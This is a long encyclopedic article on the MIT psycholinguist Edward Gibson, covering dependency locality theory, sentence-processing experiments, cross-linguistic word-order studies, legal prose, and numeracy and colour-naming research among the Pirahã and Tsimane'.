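# Edward Gibson: psycholinguist and founder of MIT's TedLab

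## Education, early research and the founding of TedLab

Edward Gibson, known as Ted, is a Canadian psycholinguist and a professor in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he runs a laboratory called TedLab. Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce, understand and learn language. Gibson is best known for the dependency locality theory, which holds that connecting two words in a sentence takes more effort the further apart they are. He has also done fieldwork with two Amazonian peoples, the Pirahã in Brazil and the Tsimane' in Bolivia. In *Syntax: A Cognitive Approach* (2025), he sets out his view of grammar. It is the first book he wrote alone, though MIT News' *Q&A* calls it his first book; he had earlier co-written *Coherence in Natural Language* (2006) with Florian Wolf.

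### From computer science to language

Gibson was born in Toronto in 1962 and took a double major in mathematics and computer science at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, according to his short biography, *Ted Gibson*. Some time between 1983 and 1985 he took a class in artificial intelligence that included a section on natural language. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Edward Gibson*, he remembered the material as "just a bunch of hacks", with no real theory behind it. He concluded that the area was interesting but lacked good work, and he went to Cambridge for a one-year master's course without having taken a single class on language. He decided to study the form of sentences rather than their meaning because form looked easier.

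Gibson received an MPhil in computer speech and language processing from Cambridge in 1986 and began a doctorate in computational linguistics at Carnegie Mellon University that year. The programme was in the Philosophy Department and did not formally include psychology, but Stimmel (2016) reports in *Solving the Puzzle of Language* that Gibson regularly talked with the university's psychologists and built their subject into his thesis. Neurotree, an online database of academic supervision, lists Robin Clark and the linguist Daniel Everett as his doctoral mentors.

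### Two ways to draw a sentence

Gibson's work turns on how one describes the structure of a sentence. Take an example from the interview, "Two dogs entered a room." Some of its words combine in meaning, and in each such pair one word, the head, governs the other, the dependent. The link between them is a dependency. A dependency grammar describes the sentence with these links and nothing else:

```
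        entered
        /     \
     dogs     room
      |        |
     two       a
```

The root is "entered", since the sentence reports an event of entering. Every other word has exactly one head. Gibson credits this notation to the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, who was working on it in the 1930s, and sees the ancient Indian grammarian Pāṇini as a forerunner.

Noam Chomsky's early work, in the 1950s, used phrase structure instead: words group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. A few rules suffice for the example. A sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), and the verb phrase consists of a verb (V) and another noun phrase:

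```
S
├── NP   two dogs
└── VP
    ├── V    entered
    └── NP   a room
```

This tree contains nodes, such as VP, that are not words. Gibson does not think the difference matters much, because for any grammar of either kind, one can write a grammar of the other that generates the same sentences. He prefers dependencies because their lengths are easy to see. "Dogs" is next to its head, and "room" is two words away from the same head.

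His real quarrel with Chomsky concerns movement, also called transformation: a rule that derives one sentence form from another by moving words or phrases. Compare a statement with the matching question:

```
Two dogs will enter the room.
Will two dogs ____ enter the room?
```

In Chomsky's account, the grammar forms a question by starting with the word order of the statement and moving "will" to the front. Gibson now holds that nothing moves and that English has two related versions of "will" with different word orders. In his doctoral work and first years at MIT, however, he took Chomsky's framework for granted.

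### The thesis: when memory runs out

Gibson's 1991 thesis has the title *A Computational Theory of Human Linguistic Processing: Memory Limitations and Processing Breakdown*. A conference paper from the same period, Gibson's *A Computational Theory of Processing Overload and Garden-Path Effects* (1990), gives the core of the model. Each unfinished piece of a sentence places a load on working memory, and understanding breaks down when the total exceeds a fixed capacity, K:

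A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + Aₙxₙ > K

Here each x is the load from one kind of unmet requirement, and each A is the number of times it occurs at that point in the sentence. Gibson assigned one unit of load to any noun phrase that could have a role in an event (who does what to whom) but did not yet have one. He assigned another to any word that required a complement if no content word of that complement had appeared yet. He derived both from Chomsky's 1981 Government and Binding theory, which requires a finished sentence to satisfy certain principles. Gibson treated each temporary violation of those principles as a source of load.

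In "The man that Mary likes eats fish", the load peaks at three units, just after "that". At that point "the man" has no role, the silent element that represents it inside the relative clause has none either, and "that" needs a clause to follow it. Readers understand this sentence easily. "The man that the woman that the dog bit likes eats fish" puts another clause inside the first. This is centre embedding, the placing of a clause in the middle of another, so that the reader must hold the outer one in memory. The load reaches five units at the second "that", and the sentence is close to incomprehensible. Gibson then put the same noun phrase after a verb, in "I saw the man that the woman that the dog bit likes." "The man" gets its role at once, which lowers the peak to four, but the sentence is still too hard to follow. Human capacity should therefore lie between three and four units.

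Gibson used the same units to explain why some sentences mislead readers. He proposed that people keep several analyses of an ambiguous sentence at once and drop an analysis when it requires markedly more units than a rival. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the reader takes "raced" as the main verb, which requires no units. The correct analysis ("the horse that someone raced") requires two units at that point, so the reader has already dropped it when "fell" arrives. "The bird found in the room was dead" has almost the same structure but causes no trouble. Because "found" needs an object, the wrong analysis requires one unit, and the difference is small enough that the reader keeps both analyses.

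Gibson set the capacity using English, then tested it on other languages. Dutch allows several noun phrases to come before their verbs, and speakers accept three in a row ("that Jan Piet the children saw help swim") but not four. The same is true of Japanese. This is a good result for a theory with so few adjustable parts, but the data were thin. The paper reports no experiment and relies on acceptability judgments, for which Gibson thanks five informants by name. The model also counted unfinished items without considering how long each had been waiting. Gibson added distance later, in the dependency locality theory.

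### "Triggers": a learner that gets stuck

Gibson spent the 1991–92 academic year at MIT as a postdoctoral fellow, working with the linguist Kenneth Wexler on how children acquire grammar. *Triggers* (Gibson and Wexler, 1994) starts from Chomsky's view that all languages share a universal grammar, made up of a set of principles and a finite number of parameters. A parameter works like a switch, and each language has its own settings. Forty two-way switches allow about a trillion grammars, far too many for a child to try in turn. Linguists had therefore assumed that for each switch the child hears some sentence, called a trigger, that is grammatical only under the right setting.

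Gibson and Wexler turned this assumption into an explicit procedure. If the learner's current grammar can analyse a sentence, nothing changes. If it can't, the learner picks a single parameter at random and flips it (the Single Value Constraint), keeping the new setting only if the grammar can now analyse the sentence (the Greediness Constraint). Both constraints were psychologically motivated, since children have little memory to spare and do not seem to change their grammar drastically from one day to the next.

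Whether this works depends on the grammars. Gibson and Wexler tested it on three parameters: whether the subject comes first or last, whether the object comes before or after the verb, and whether the language moves the finite verb into second position, as German and Dutch do. These parameters produce eight grammars, and so 56 pairs of a starting grammar and a different target. A computer search found six pairs in which the learner can never reach the target.

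In one of them, a child learning English has settled on a verb-second grammar whose underlying order is verb, object, subject. The child can't analyze "Yesterday Hans bought the book" because this grammar requires a verb straight after "yesterday". Switching verb-second off leaves the underlying order, which would give "Yesterday bought the book Hans." Changing either of the other parameters leaves verb-second on, so the verb still has to follow "yesterday". Since no single change helps, the child keeps the wrong grammar. Of the twelve English sentence patterns in the model, six already fit that grammar and the other six all fail in this way. Changing two parameters at once would let the child leave the wrong grammar, but the procedure allows only one change at a time.

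Gibson and Wexler's preferred remedy was to assume that children start with verb-second switched off and don't change it until they have set the other parameters. In *Learning from Triggers*, Berwick and Niyogi (1996) modelled the learner as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and counted twelve problem pairs, six more than Gibson and Wexler had. In the additional six, one path leads to the target and another into a trap, and the learner fails with a probability between 0.08 and 0.5. Gibson and Wexler had described such paths in their text but left them out of their count. Berwick and Niyogi also showed that a learner who drops either constraint never gets stuck and needs fewer examples. This result is evidence against the learning procedure, but not against the idea of parameters.

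Gibson, too, was trying to save that idea. *Triggers* concludes that the theory needs "only slight modifications", and its acknowledgements include both Chomsky and Everett. Three years later he was still working on the problem, as a co-author of *Cue-based learners in parametric language systems* (Bertolo, Broihier and colleagues, 1997).

### The laboratory at MIT

MIT appointed Gibson assistant professor of brain and cognitive sciences in 1993 and associate professor in both that department and Linguistics and Philosophy in 1997. He received tenure on 1 July 2000, according to MIT News' *Corporation committee awards tenure to 23 faculty members*, and became a full professor on 1 July 2005, according to MIT News' *Faculty members awarded tenure*. The name TedLab already appears in a project entry dated 1 May 2001 in MIT ILP's *Prof. Edward Albert Fletcher Gibson*. Gibson was supervising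 students before then, and the earliest former student on TedLab's *People* page dates from 1995.

The lab mainly runs simple behavioural experiments. In reading studies, a computer records how long participants take to read sentences, and slow reading suggests difficulty. In judgment studies, participants rate how natural sentences sound. The group also counts constructions in corpora, large collections of text, to see what people say and write outside experiments. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the lab also uses statistical modelling and, jointly with other labs, brain imaging.

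Crowdsourcing made judgment studies cheap. In the 2010 mailing-list thread *unhappiness*, Gibson told fellow linguists that 50 or more people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would answer a survey of about 50 items within a couple of hours, for roughly a dollar each. Gibson, Steven Piantadosi and Evelina Fedorenko released the Turkolizer, free software for running such surveys. It is recommended to students in the slides of a 2017 course on MIT OpenCourseWare.

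### Whose judgment counts as data?

The post was part of a campaign against a common practice in linguistics, in which researchers support a theory with example sentences that they judge good or bad by their own ear, sometimes after asking a few colleagues. Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, argued that such judgments "cannot be trusted". Researchers who want a prediction to succeed tend to explain away the judgments of speakers who disagree. Colleagues may be swayed by knowing the hypothesis or by sensing which answer the researcher wants. And one sentence in a pair may sound better because of its particular words rather than its grammar.

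Their main example was the claim, which several theories had built on, that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?" Experiments with ordinary speakers found no such difference. They also conceded that Gibson's own thesis contained a faulty judgment.

Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff replied to Gibson and Fedorenko in the same issue. They accepted that bias is a danger but thought that demanding an experiment for every judgment "would cripple linguistic investigation", especially in languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They also pointed out that the experiment compared "what who carried" with "what who carried when", but not with "what who carried last week", which has the extra length without the extra question word. That version sounded worst of all to them, so a third question word might help after all. Their criticism of the design is fair, although they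 again relied on their own judgment for the missing comparison.

Neither side could say how often published judgments are wrong. Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze (a former student of Gibson's) and Diogo Almeida measured this in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (2013). They drew 296 sentence types at random from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of linguistic theory, and tested them with 936 participants in three kinds of task. The results agreed with the linguists' published judgments 95 percent of the time, plus or minus five points.

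That is hard to reconcile with a blanket statement that linguists' judgments cannot be trusted, but it counts less against the narrower complaint. A random sample includes many contrasts that no speaker would dispute, whereas Gibson and Fedorenko worried most about subtle ones in sentences with several clauses. A reader of the journal also cannot tell which one in twenty is wrong. In 2016, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 contrasts from the same journal. FORRT records the replication as successful in its entry on *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, and quotes the replication's finding that the differences range from very large to "small or nonexistent". As a compromise, Mahowald's group proposed testing the sentences on a small number of people.

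### The collaborators

Several of these people appear throughout Gibson's later work. Fedorenko came to him as a graduate student. She is now an associate professor at MIT and an investigator at its McGovern Institute for Brain Research, where she studies the brain's language areas. She and Gibson are married, and she suggested that he write up his approach to syntax. Piantadosi, a student in the lab until 2011, is at the University of California, Berkeley. Mahowald left in 2016 and is at the University of Texas at Austin. Richard Futrell, a graduate student from 2012 to 2017, worked with Gibson on word order and sentence processing and went on to the University of California, Irvine.

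Everett is Gibson's oldest connection, from the Carnegie Mellon years. In 2007 he invited Gibson to Brazil to run experiments with the Pirahã. By 2016, when Stimmel wrote about the two of them, Everett was dean of arts and sciences at Bentley University in Massachusetts.

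## Distance between words and the difficulty of sentences

Gibson's 1991 thesis measured difficulty by counting the unfinished pieces of a sentence. That count cannot explain a contrast that the linguist Elizabeth Cowper noticed in 1976, between sentences like these:

- The fact that the clerk who the manager hired stole office supplies worried the director.
- The director who the fact that the clerk stole office supplies worried hired the manager.

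Both sentences are double centre embeddings, and at the worst point in each the reader has five links open. Yet the first is much easier to understand. Gibson (2025) points out in *Syntax* that the links differ in length. The longest spans 11 words in both sentences, but the next two span 7 and 5 words in the easier one and 9 and 7 in the harder one.

### Integration and storage

Gibson added distance to the theory in a 1998 paper. Gibson (2000), in *The dependency locality theory*, then gave the theory the form that later researchers have tested, which has two kinds of cost. Integration cost is the effort of connecting a new word to an earlier one, and it grows with the distance between them. Storage cost is the effort of keeping track of what is still needed to complete the sentence. In the 1998 paper, Gibson also tried a version in which storage cost grew with distance, but Warren and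 Gibson (2002), in *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity*, report that this version had empirical and conceptual problems.

In Gibson's theory, distance makes a sentence harder because memory fades. To connect a verb to its subject, the reader has to reactivate the subject in memory, and its activation drops further when the words in between take more work to process. Gibson assumed that building a representation of something new takes the most work, so he measured distance in new discourse referents, the people, things and events that a sentence mentions for the first time. Nouns and tensed verbs usually introduce a new referent, but "the" and "who" do not. "I" and "you" don't either, because every conversation already has a speaker and a listener.

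In Warren and Gibson's way of counting, a link costs one unit for each new referent since the earlier word, including any that the current word introduces. For two sentences about a reporter, the rule gives these integration costs:

```
The  reporter  who  the  senator  attacked  admitted  the  error
 0      1       0    0      1        3         3       0     1

The  reporter  who  attacked  the  senator  admitted  the  error
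 0      1       0      1       0      1        3       0     1
```

The difference is at "attacked". In the first sentence this verb has to connect to its subject, "the senator", which takes one unit because the attack is new. It also has to connect to "who", which stands for its object, and that takes two units because both the senator and the attack are new since "who". In the second sentence "who" is the subject and comes right before the verb, so "attacked" takes only one unit. "Admitted" takes three units in both sentences, for the senator, the attack and the admission. The theory therefore predicts which sentence is harder and where readers will slow down.

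Storage cost peaks earlier in the harder sentence, at "senator". It reaches three units there because the reader is waiting for a verb for each of the two nouns and for the object position that belongs to "who".

### Why two embeddings are too many

A second clause can be embedded inside the first, as in "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president." The two links at "met" are one and two units long, as the links at "attacked" were before. The links at "attacked" are now three and four units long, and the link from "ignored" back to "reporter" is five. The total at "attacked" is seven units, while no verb in the sentence with one embedded clause had more than three. This matters because, according to Warren and Gibson, how hard a sentence seems depends largely on its hardest point.

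Storage demands are also high at "Mary", where Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, count five units, for three missing verbs and two missing object positions. Storage and integration draw on the same limited resources, so a reader storing this much has little left for integration. "Mary met the senator who attacked the reporter who ignored the president" describes the same events but never requires more than one unit of storage.

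Replacing "Mary" with "I" shortens every link that crosses it by one unit. This fits the old observation that people can follow "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign", although it is doubly embedded. Warren and Gibson asked 40 English speakers to rate 20 such sentences from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). The innermost subject was "I" or "you", a short name such as "Jen", a description such as "the scientist", or a pronoun such as "they" with nobody to refer to. Sentences with "I" or "you" were rated easier than the rest, which did not differ from one another. The result for "they" is the most informative because "they" is a short, common pronoun like "I", but here the reader has to invent someone for it to refer to.

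Their later experiments suggested that a simple division into old and new referents is too crude, and that difficulty depends on how accessible a referent is. It also depends on how similar the noun phrases are. Peter Gordon and colleagues (2001) found that people read "saw" more slowly in "It was John that Bill saw" than in "It was John that the lawyer saw", although the second has one more word between "John" and "saw". Two names interfere with each other more than a name and a description do. Gibson now thinks that such interference is probably why distance makes sentences harder, and regards the exact measure of distance as unsettled.

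### Reading times, and surprisal as a rival

Grodner and Gibson (2005) tested the theory in two self-paced reading studies, in which participants press a key to bring up each word. In the first, people read sentences such as "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story" and versions with "who sent the photographer" instead. They were slowest at "hoped" in both versions and at "sent" in the version with "who the photographer sent", which are the points where the theory predicts the most difficulty.

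The second study used six sentence types, from "The nurse supervised the administrator" to "The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised scolded the medic". In the last of these, the links ending at "supervised" total 14 words, and the one ending at "scolded" is 10 words. Reading time correlated strongly with this measure, but most words had a total of only 0 or 1, so the correlation depends on a few long links.

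Eye-tracking experiments replicated the result, but two studies of ordinary text did not. Vera Demberg and Frank Keller (2008) found no relation between link length and reading time in newspaper articles, and Cory Shain and colleagues (2016) found no significant relation in stories. Gibson suggests that the effect may show up only in very complex sentences, or that long links may be harder for speakers than for readers. He grants that nobody yet understands the relation properly.

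The main rival account starts from prediction. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given what came before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of one in eight has three bits. Words with higher surprisal should take longer to read. Levy (2013) presents memory and prediction as the two broad approaches to comprehension difficulty, and they differ on where the reporter sentences should be hard. English speakers use clauses like "who the senator attacked" less often than clauses like "who attacked the senator". Surprisal therefore predicts extra difficulty at "the senator", where the reader finds out which kind of clause it is, while dependency locality predicts it at "attacked". Grodner and Gibson found the slowdown at the embedded verb and concluded that theories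 based purely on experience do not easily explain it.

Other results support accounts based on prediction. In German and Hindi, where the verb often comes last, experiments have found that people read the verb faster when more words come before it. Those words help readers guess the verb, a benefit that dependency locality leaves out. Kajikawa and colleagues note that some studies of ordinary text have also linked higher integration cost to faster reading.

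In 2020 Richard Futrell, Gibson and Roger Levy combined the two ideas in lossy-context surprisal. They assumed that readers do predict each word, but from an imperfect memory of the context. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, give the definition, which comes to this:

difficulty(w) ∝ E[−log P(w | m)]

Here m is what the reader remembers of the context, and E is the average over the different things the reader might remember. With perfect memory, the formula reduces to ordinary surprisal. If readers tend to forget words from further back, they may have forgotten a distant subject by the time they reach its verb, so the verb is harder to predict and difficulty grows with distance. But if the words in between are good clues to the verb and the reader still remembers them, the verb becomes easier. The theory can thus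 account for both locality and its reversal, though its prediction for any given sentence depends on an assumption about how memory fades.

### The brain study and the return of storage cost

Shain, Gibson and others revisited the question in 2022 using functional magnetic resonance imaging. They scanned 78 people while they listened to stories from a set of ten, each about 1,000 words long and designed to contain more rare words and constructions than usual. The team compared several families of memory theories on half of the data, then tested the most successful measures on the other half.

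In the first half, six of eight versions of integration cost predicted brain activity, and so did storage cost. Eleven measures based on a parsing method from computer science and one from a general theory of memory did not. In the second half, the best version of integration cost predicted activity in the language network, the mostly left-sided areas that respond to language, but not in areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. The effect remained after accounting for surprisal and was about as large as that of the best surprisal measure. Storage cost had no significant effect in the second half.

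This is strong evidence that distance matters beyond sentences designed to be difficult, but the best-performing version differs slightly from the 2000 theory. It adds difficulty for verbs, treats a list such as "a cake, streamers, balloons" as one referent, and merges several expectations of the same verb into one. Shain's group justified some of these changes with little more than intuitions about single examples. But they chose the version using one half of the data and tested it on the other, which guards against a chance fit.

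Kajikawa and colleagues later revived storage cost in another form. They replaced the count of missing words with the number of bits by which each word so far improves the prediction of the rest of the sentence, summed over those words. To estimate this, they hid one word at a time from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how much its predictions changed. Across 30 pairs of sentences, double centre embeddings averaged 303 bits and their easier counterparts 251. The gap between the two types of reporter sentence was similar, at 171 bits against 132.

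The new measure also improved predictions of reading times in two large English datasets. It correlates only moderately with the older count (r = 0.34), and the two explain largely separate parts of the variation in reading times. Isono and colleagues (2025) found that a version of the older count predicted Japanese reading times better than integration cost did. These results fit poorly with Gibson's view that reading times are not very sensitive to unfinished links.

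### Giving up silent elements

Gibson has also used distance to settle a question about grammar. In Chomsky's theories, a phrase that moves to the front of its clause leaves a silent, "empty" element behind, and the phrase connects to its verb through that element. Gibson's thesis counted such elements as a source of load. Martin Pickering and Guy Barry (1991) argued against them with pairs like this one:

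- the saucer on which Mary put the cup into which she poured the milk
- the saucer which Mary put the cup which she poured the milk into on

The first phrase is easy to understand and the second is nearly impossible. In an analysis without empty elements, "on" links directly to "put" in the first phrase and "into" to "poured", and no link is longer than 4 words. In the second, "on" comes 11 words after the "which" it belongs to and 9 words after "put".

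If sentences contain empty elements, the easy phrase should be hard too. People normally say "put the cup on the saucer", with the object first, so the empty element has to come after the whole object, "the cup into which she poured the milk". That puts it 13 words from "on" and 10 from "put".

In 1993 Gibson and Gregory Hickok defended empty elements against this argument. They proposed that the reader adds the empty element as soon as the verb arrives and later fits the object in front of it, so the extra distance adds no difficulty. Gibson now calls this solution "messy". If readers can fit in later words without added difficulty, it is hard to see why "Mary threw the important documents that she brought home yesterday away" sounds so bad, since a reader could expect "away" as soon as "threw" appears. If instead no link to an empty element added difficulty, the theory would no longer predict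 the extra difficulty at "attacked" in "who the senator attacked", which comes from such a link.

Direct searches for empty elements have not succeeded either. Janet Nicol and David Swinney (1989) played people sentences such as "the apple which the baby threw" and then showed them a word on a screen. Listeners recognised a related word like "fruit" faster than an unrelated one like "bench", as if they had just met a silent "apple". Gail McKoon and colleagues noticed that fruit is also a more natural thing to throw than a bench. When they used words that fitted the verb equally well, the effect disappeared.

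### Short links across languages

If long links between words make sentences harder to understand, speakers should avoid them when they have a choice. David Temperley (2007) found this pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*, where the first of two phrases after a verb averages 3.0 words and the second 6.0. Putting the shorter phrase first keeps both phrases close to the verb.

Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Gibson (2015) looked for the same tendency in 37 languages. For each sentence in a parsed corpus, they added up the distances between grammatically linked words and compared the total with those of 100 scrambled versions. "Mary threw away the important documents that she brought home yesterday" has a total of 18 words, while one random order of the same words has a total of 40. A fairer test shuffles each word only with its own dependents, so that no links cross, and one such order has a total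 of 28. The real sentences had shorter links than either kind of scramble in every language. Futrell, Levy and Gibson (2020) extended the comparison to 53 languages.

The margin between real sentences and scrambled ones varies a great deal across languages. Chinese barely differs from the fairer scrambles, and Gibson has no explanation. The Latin corpus contains a lot of poetry, which may affect its result. Korean is much closer to the scrambles than Japanese, which has similar grammar, probably because the Japanese corpus treats case endings as separate words and the Korean one does not. Comparisons between languages are therefore less reliable than the general result.

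Short links also explain a pattern that the linguist Joseph Greenberg described in 1963. Languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions ("to monkeys"), while languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, usually have postpositions ("monkeys to"). In the World Atlas of Language Structures, 454 of 495 verb-object languages have prepositions and 472 of 486 object-verb languages have postpositions.

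The reason is that "to" has a link to the verb and another to the noun, and both are short if it stands between them. Gibson illustrates this with "Alfred said that Lana gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", using English words in each order:

| Order | Position of "to" | Total length of links in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object, preposition | gave pizza **to** monkeys who wanted bananas | 13 |
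| Verb before object, postposition | gave pizza monkeys who wanted bananas **to** | 20 |
| Verb last, postposition | bananas who wanted monkeys **to** pizza Lana gave | 15 |
| Verb last, preposition | **to** bananas who wanted monkeys pizza Lana gave | 22 |

The position of adjectives, by contrast, does not depend on that of the verb. This fits the theory, because an adjective is usually a single word and adds little length wherever it goes. Relative clauses fit less well. They can be long, so keeping linked words close together would require object-verb languages to put them before the noun, but only 132 of 245 such languages do. Some other factor, which Gibson cannot explain, seems to favour putting the noun first.

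Followers of Chomsky attribute the match between verbs and prepositions to a single parameter that puts all heads before their dependents or all after. Gibson, who once worked on such parameters, has abandoned the approach. Such a parameter allows no exceptions, but 41 verb-object languages have postpositions. The parameters that he, Wexler and Stefano Bertolo collected from the literature also allowed billions of languages, almost none of which exist. He leaves open Jennifer Culbertson and Simon Kirby's (2016) alternative explanation that consistent orders are easier to learn.

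### Legal prose

Legal English goes against the tendency to keep links between words short. Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Gibson (2022) traced much of its difficulty to centre embedding. Gibson gives counts of 0.72 centre-embedded clauses per sentence in contracts and 0.80 in the US criminal code, compared with at most 0.39 in each of nine other kinds of text, including academic writing. A typical contract begins a clause with "any payment or benefit by the Company", then inserts a 22-word definition in brackets before reaching "would be subject to excise tax".

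For an experiment, the three wrote plain versions of 12 contract excerpts, turning such definitions into separate sentences. They also replaced rare words, passives and passages in capitals, and worked with two linguists until everyone agreed that the content was the same. Participants answered questions about the plain versions more accurately and remembered much more of them. Centre embedding accounted for most of the difference in recall, rare words accounted for a little, and passives and capitals made no difference.

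In a 2023 study, more than 100 US lawyers did better than laypeople overall, but they too understood and remembered the plain versions of legal texts better, and they preferred them even for professional use. Yet the proportion of sentences in US laws with a centre-embedded clause stayed at about 40 percent from 1950 to 2010, despite several presidents' campaigns for plain language. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson suggest that people write this way because it sounds official, much as a magic spell has to sound like a spell. Gibson and his colleagues have never found a centre-embedded legal sentence whose meaning they could not express without the embedding.

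## The case that language is for communication

Short links between words make a sentence easier to say and understand. From 2007, Gibson looked for similar ways that use shapes vocabulary, first in the Amazon and later in large collections of text. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson combined this work with brain research to argue that people use language mainly to tell each other things and that thinking does not depend on it, which is nearly the opposite of Chomsky's view.

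### Number without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian rainforest who speak only their own language. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that they had words for roughly "one", "two" and "many", and that they could not exactly match sets of more than about three objects, even with both sets in front of them. This suggested that people without number words lack the idea of an exact quantity. Such a limit would be a strong case of the hypothesis, named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, that a person's language determines what they can think.

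In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first tested what the Pirahã words for quantities mean. They put spools of thread on a table one at a time, up to ten, and asked Pirahã speakers how many there were. All six speakers used *hói* for one spool, then *hoí* and *baágiso* as the number grew. Four speakers did the task in reverse, starting from ten, and some of them used *hói* for as many as six spools. A word for "one", or even "roughly one", should not apply to six. The three words seem to mean something like "few", "some" and "many", which would leave Pirahã without a word for any exact number.

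The team then repeated Gordon's matching tasks with 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village. An experimenter set out between two and ten spools, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons in a line.

| Task | Position of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Evenly spaced line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven | The same line, in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
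| Orthogonal | Line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | Line behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| "Nuts in a can" | Inside a cup, after falling in one by one | 12 of 36 |

In the last three tasks the answers were roughly right, and the errors grew in proportion to the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. These tasks require a person to keep track of an exact number across time or space, which is easy for anyone who can count. The first two tasks need no memory for number, because a participant can put one balloon beside each spool, but the participant has to understand that one balloon too many is a mistake. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words do not create the idea of an exact quantity. They called the words a "cognitive technology", an invention like the alphabet that lets people store and compare exact amounts. They did not conclude that the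 Pirahã have a mental representation of a number such as seven, because matching one object at a time does not require it.

Not everyone accepted this. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* mentions that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe it and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke was concerned about experimental bias. In 2012 Caleb Everett, Daniel's son, and Keren Madora repeated the one-to-one task with other Pirahã and saw errors like those Gordon had reported. They suspected that the people in the 2008 study had benefited from number lessons years earlier.

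*The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a page by Gibson's lab at MIT, replies that none of the 2008 participants knew a counting word or could do the tasks that call for counting, and that people who fail at exact matching may think a rough match will do. Misunderstandings did happen on the 2007 trip, when the researchers asked four Pirahã to choose between two piles of sweets, such as five and six. Three asked whether the visitors had any perfume, and all four ended up taking the nearest pile. A success is harder to explain away than a failure, so the 2008 result carries more weight than the two that contradict it, though it comes from a single village.

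### Counting among the Tsimane'

In 2012 Gibson first visited the Tsimane', a people who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. Their language has number words up to 100, but they have little reason to count in daily life. To find out which number words a child understands, researchers put eight coins on a sheet of paper and ask the child for one, two, five and so on. Children in industrialised countries learn "one", "two", "three" and sometimes "four" separately, then grasp the rest of the list at once, so researchers don't find children who understand "five" but not "six".

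Piantadosi, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2014) found the same stages in Tsimane' children, who learn to count at about eight on average instead of three or four. The lab concludes that the amount of experience with number words matters, not age. Schooling also differs, so the comparison can't fully isolate experience, but it shows that older children don't skip stages. In a later study, some Tsimane' children who could not yet count understood exact equality, and some who could count did not. That fits the conclusion from the Pirahã that the idea is separate from the words.

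Other results show how much number words help. Vera da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, summarise a 2022 study of Tsimane' adults by Benjamin Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi. Some participants could count only to about 20 and others to 40 or beyond. Both groups did fairly well at simple matching, but in harder tasks people tended to switch to estimating once the quantity passed the highest number they could count to. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues themselves tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with 20 number words. For quantities up to 20, they did about as well as Portuguese speakers on tasks that required no speech.

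### The search for embedded clauses

Daniel Everett had made a bolder claim about Pirahã in 2005, arguing that it has no embedded clauses because the culture discourages talk about anything beyond immediate experience. Chomsky and two colleagues had proposed in 2002 that recursion, which places a phrase inside another of the same kind, is the core of the human language faculty. Other linguists disputed Everett's argument point by point and said some of the gaps he described did not exist.

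In 2016 Futrell, Gibson, Everett and others searched for embedded clauses and phrases in a corpus of Pirahã speech that Everett and the missionary Steve Sheldon had collected. They found no unambiguous example, but could not rule embedding out because some sentences allow more than one analysis. Even if Pirahã clearly lacked embedding, that would not settle the argument with Chomsky, who can reply that his claim is about what people can learn, and that a language need not use all of it.

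### How well a colour word identifies a colour

Colour offered a way to measure how useful a vocabulary is. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, asked speakers of Tsimane', Bolivian Spanish and English to name 80 coloured chips. They then imagined a game in which a speaker has one chip in mind and says a colour word, and a listener has to work out which chip it is. The listener's average surprisal for a chip c is:

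S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log₂ [1 / P(c | w)]

The sum runs over all the words w that people use for the chip. P(w | c) is how often they use that word for it, and P(c | w) is the probability that a listener should assign to that chip after hearing the word. The result would be zero bits if every chip had its own word, and log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, if everyone used one word for all 80.

The average over the chips was 3.80 bits for English, 3.86 for Spanish and 4.88 for Tsimane'. An English colour word leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely chips, and a Tsimane' word about as much as a choice among 29. The most common Tsimane' words divide the colours much as the English ones do, but Tsimane' speakers agree less about which word to use.

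Reds and yellows were easier to communicate than blues and greens in all three languages, and also in the 110 languages of an older survey. The team linked this to what people talk about. In a large set of photographs, the objects that people had marked as standing out tended to have warm colours and the backgrounds cool ones. Need might also explain the differences between languages, since factories make objects that people can tell apart only by colour. Tsimane' speakers seldom used colour words for familiar objects, but used them more often for artificially coloured ones.

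The comparison of three groups cannot separate the effect of manufactured goods from that of schooling or city life. Need may also not be the only factor. A reply, *Color naming reflects both perception and need*, accepts that need plays a role, though for different reasons, and argues that perception does too.

### Word length and ambiguity

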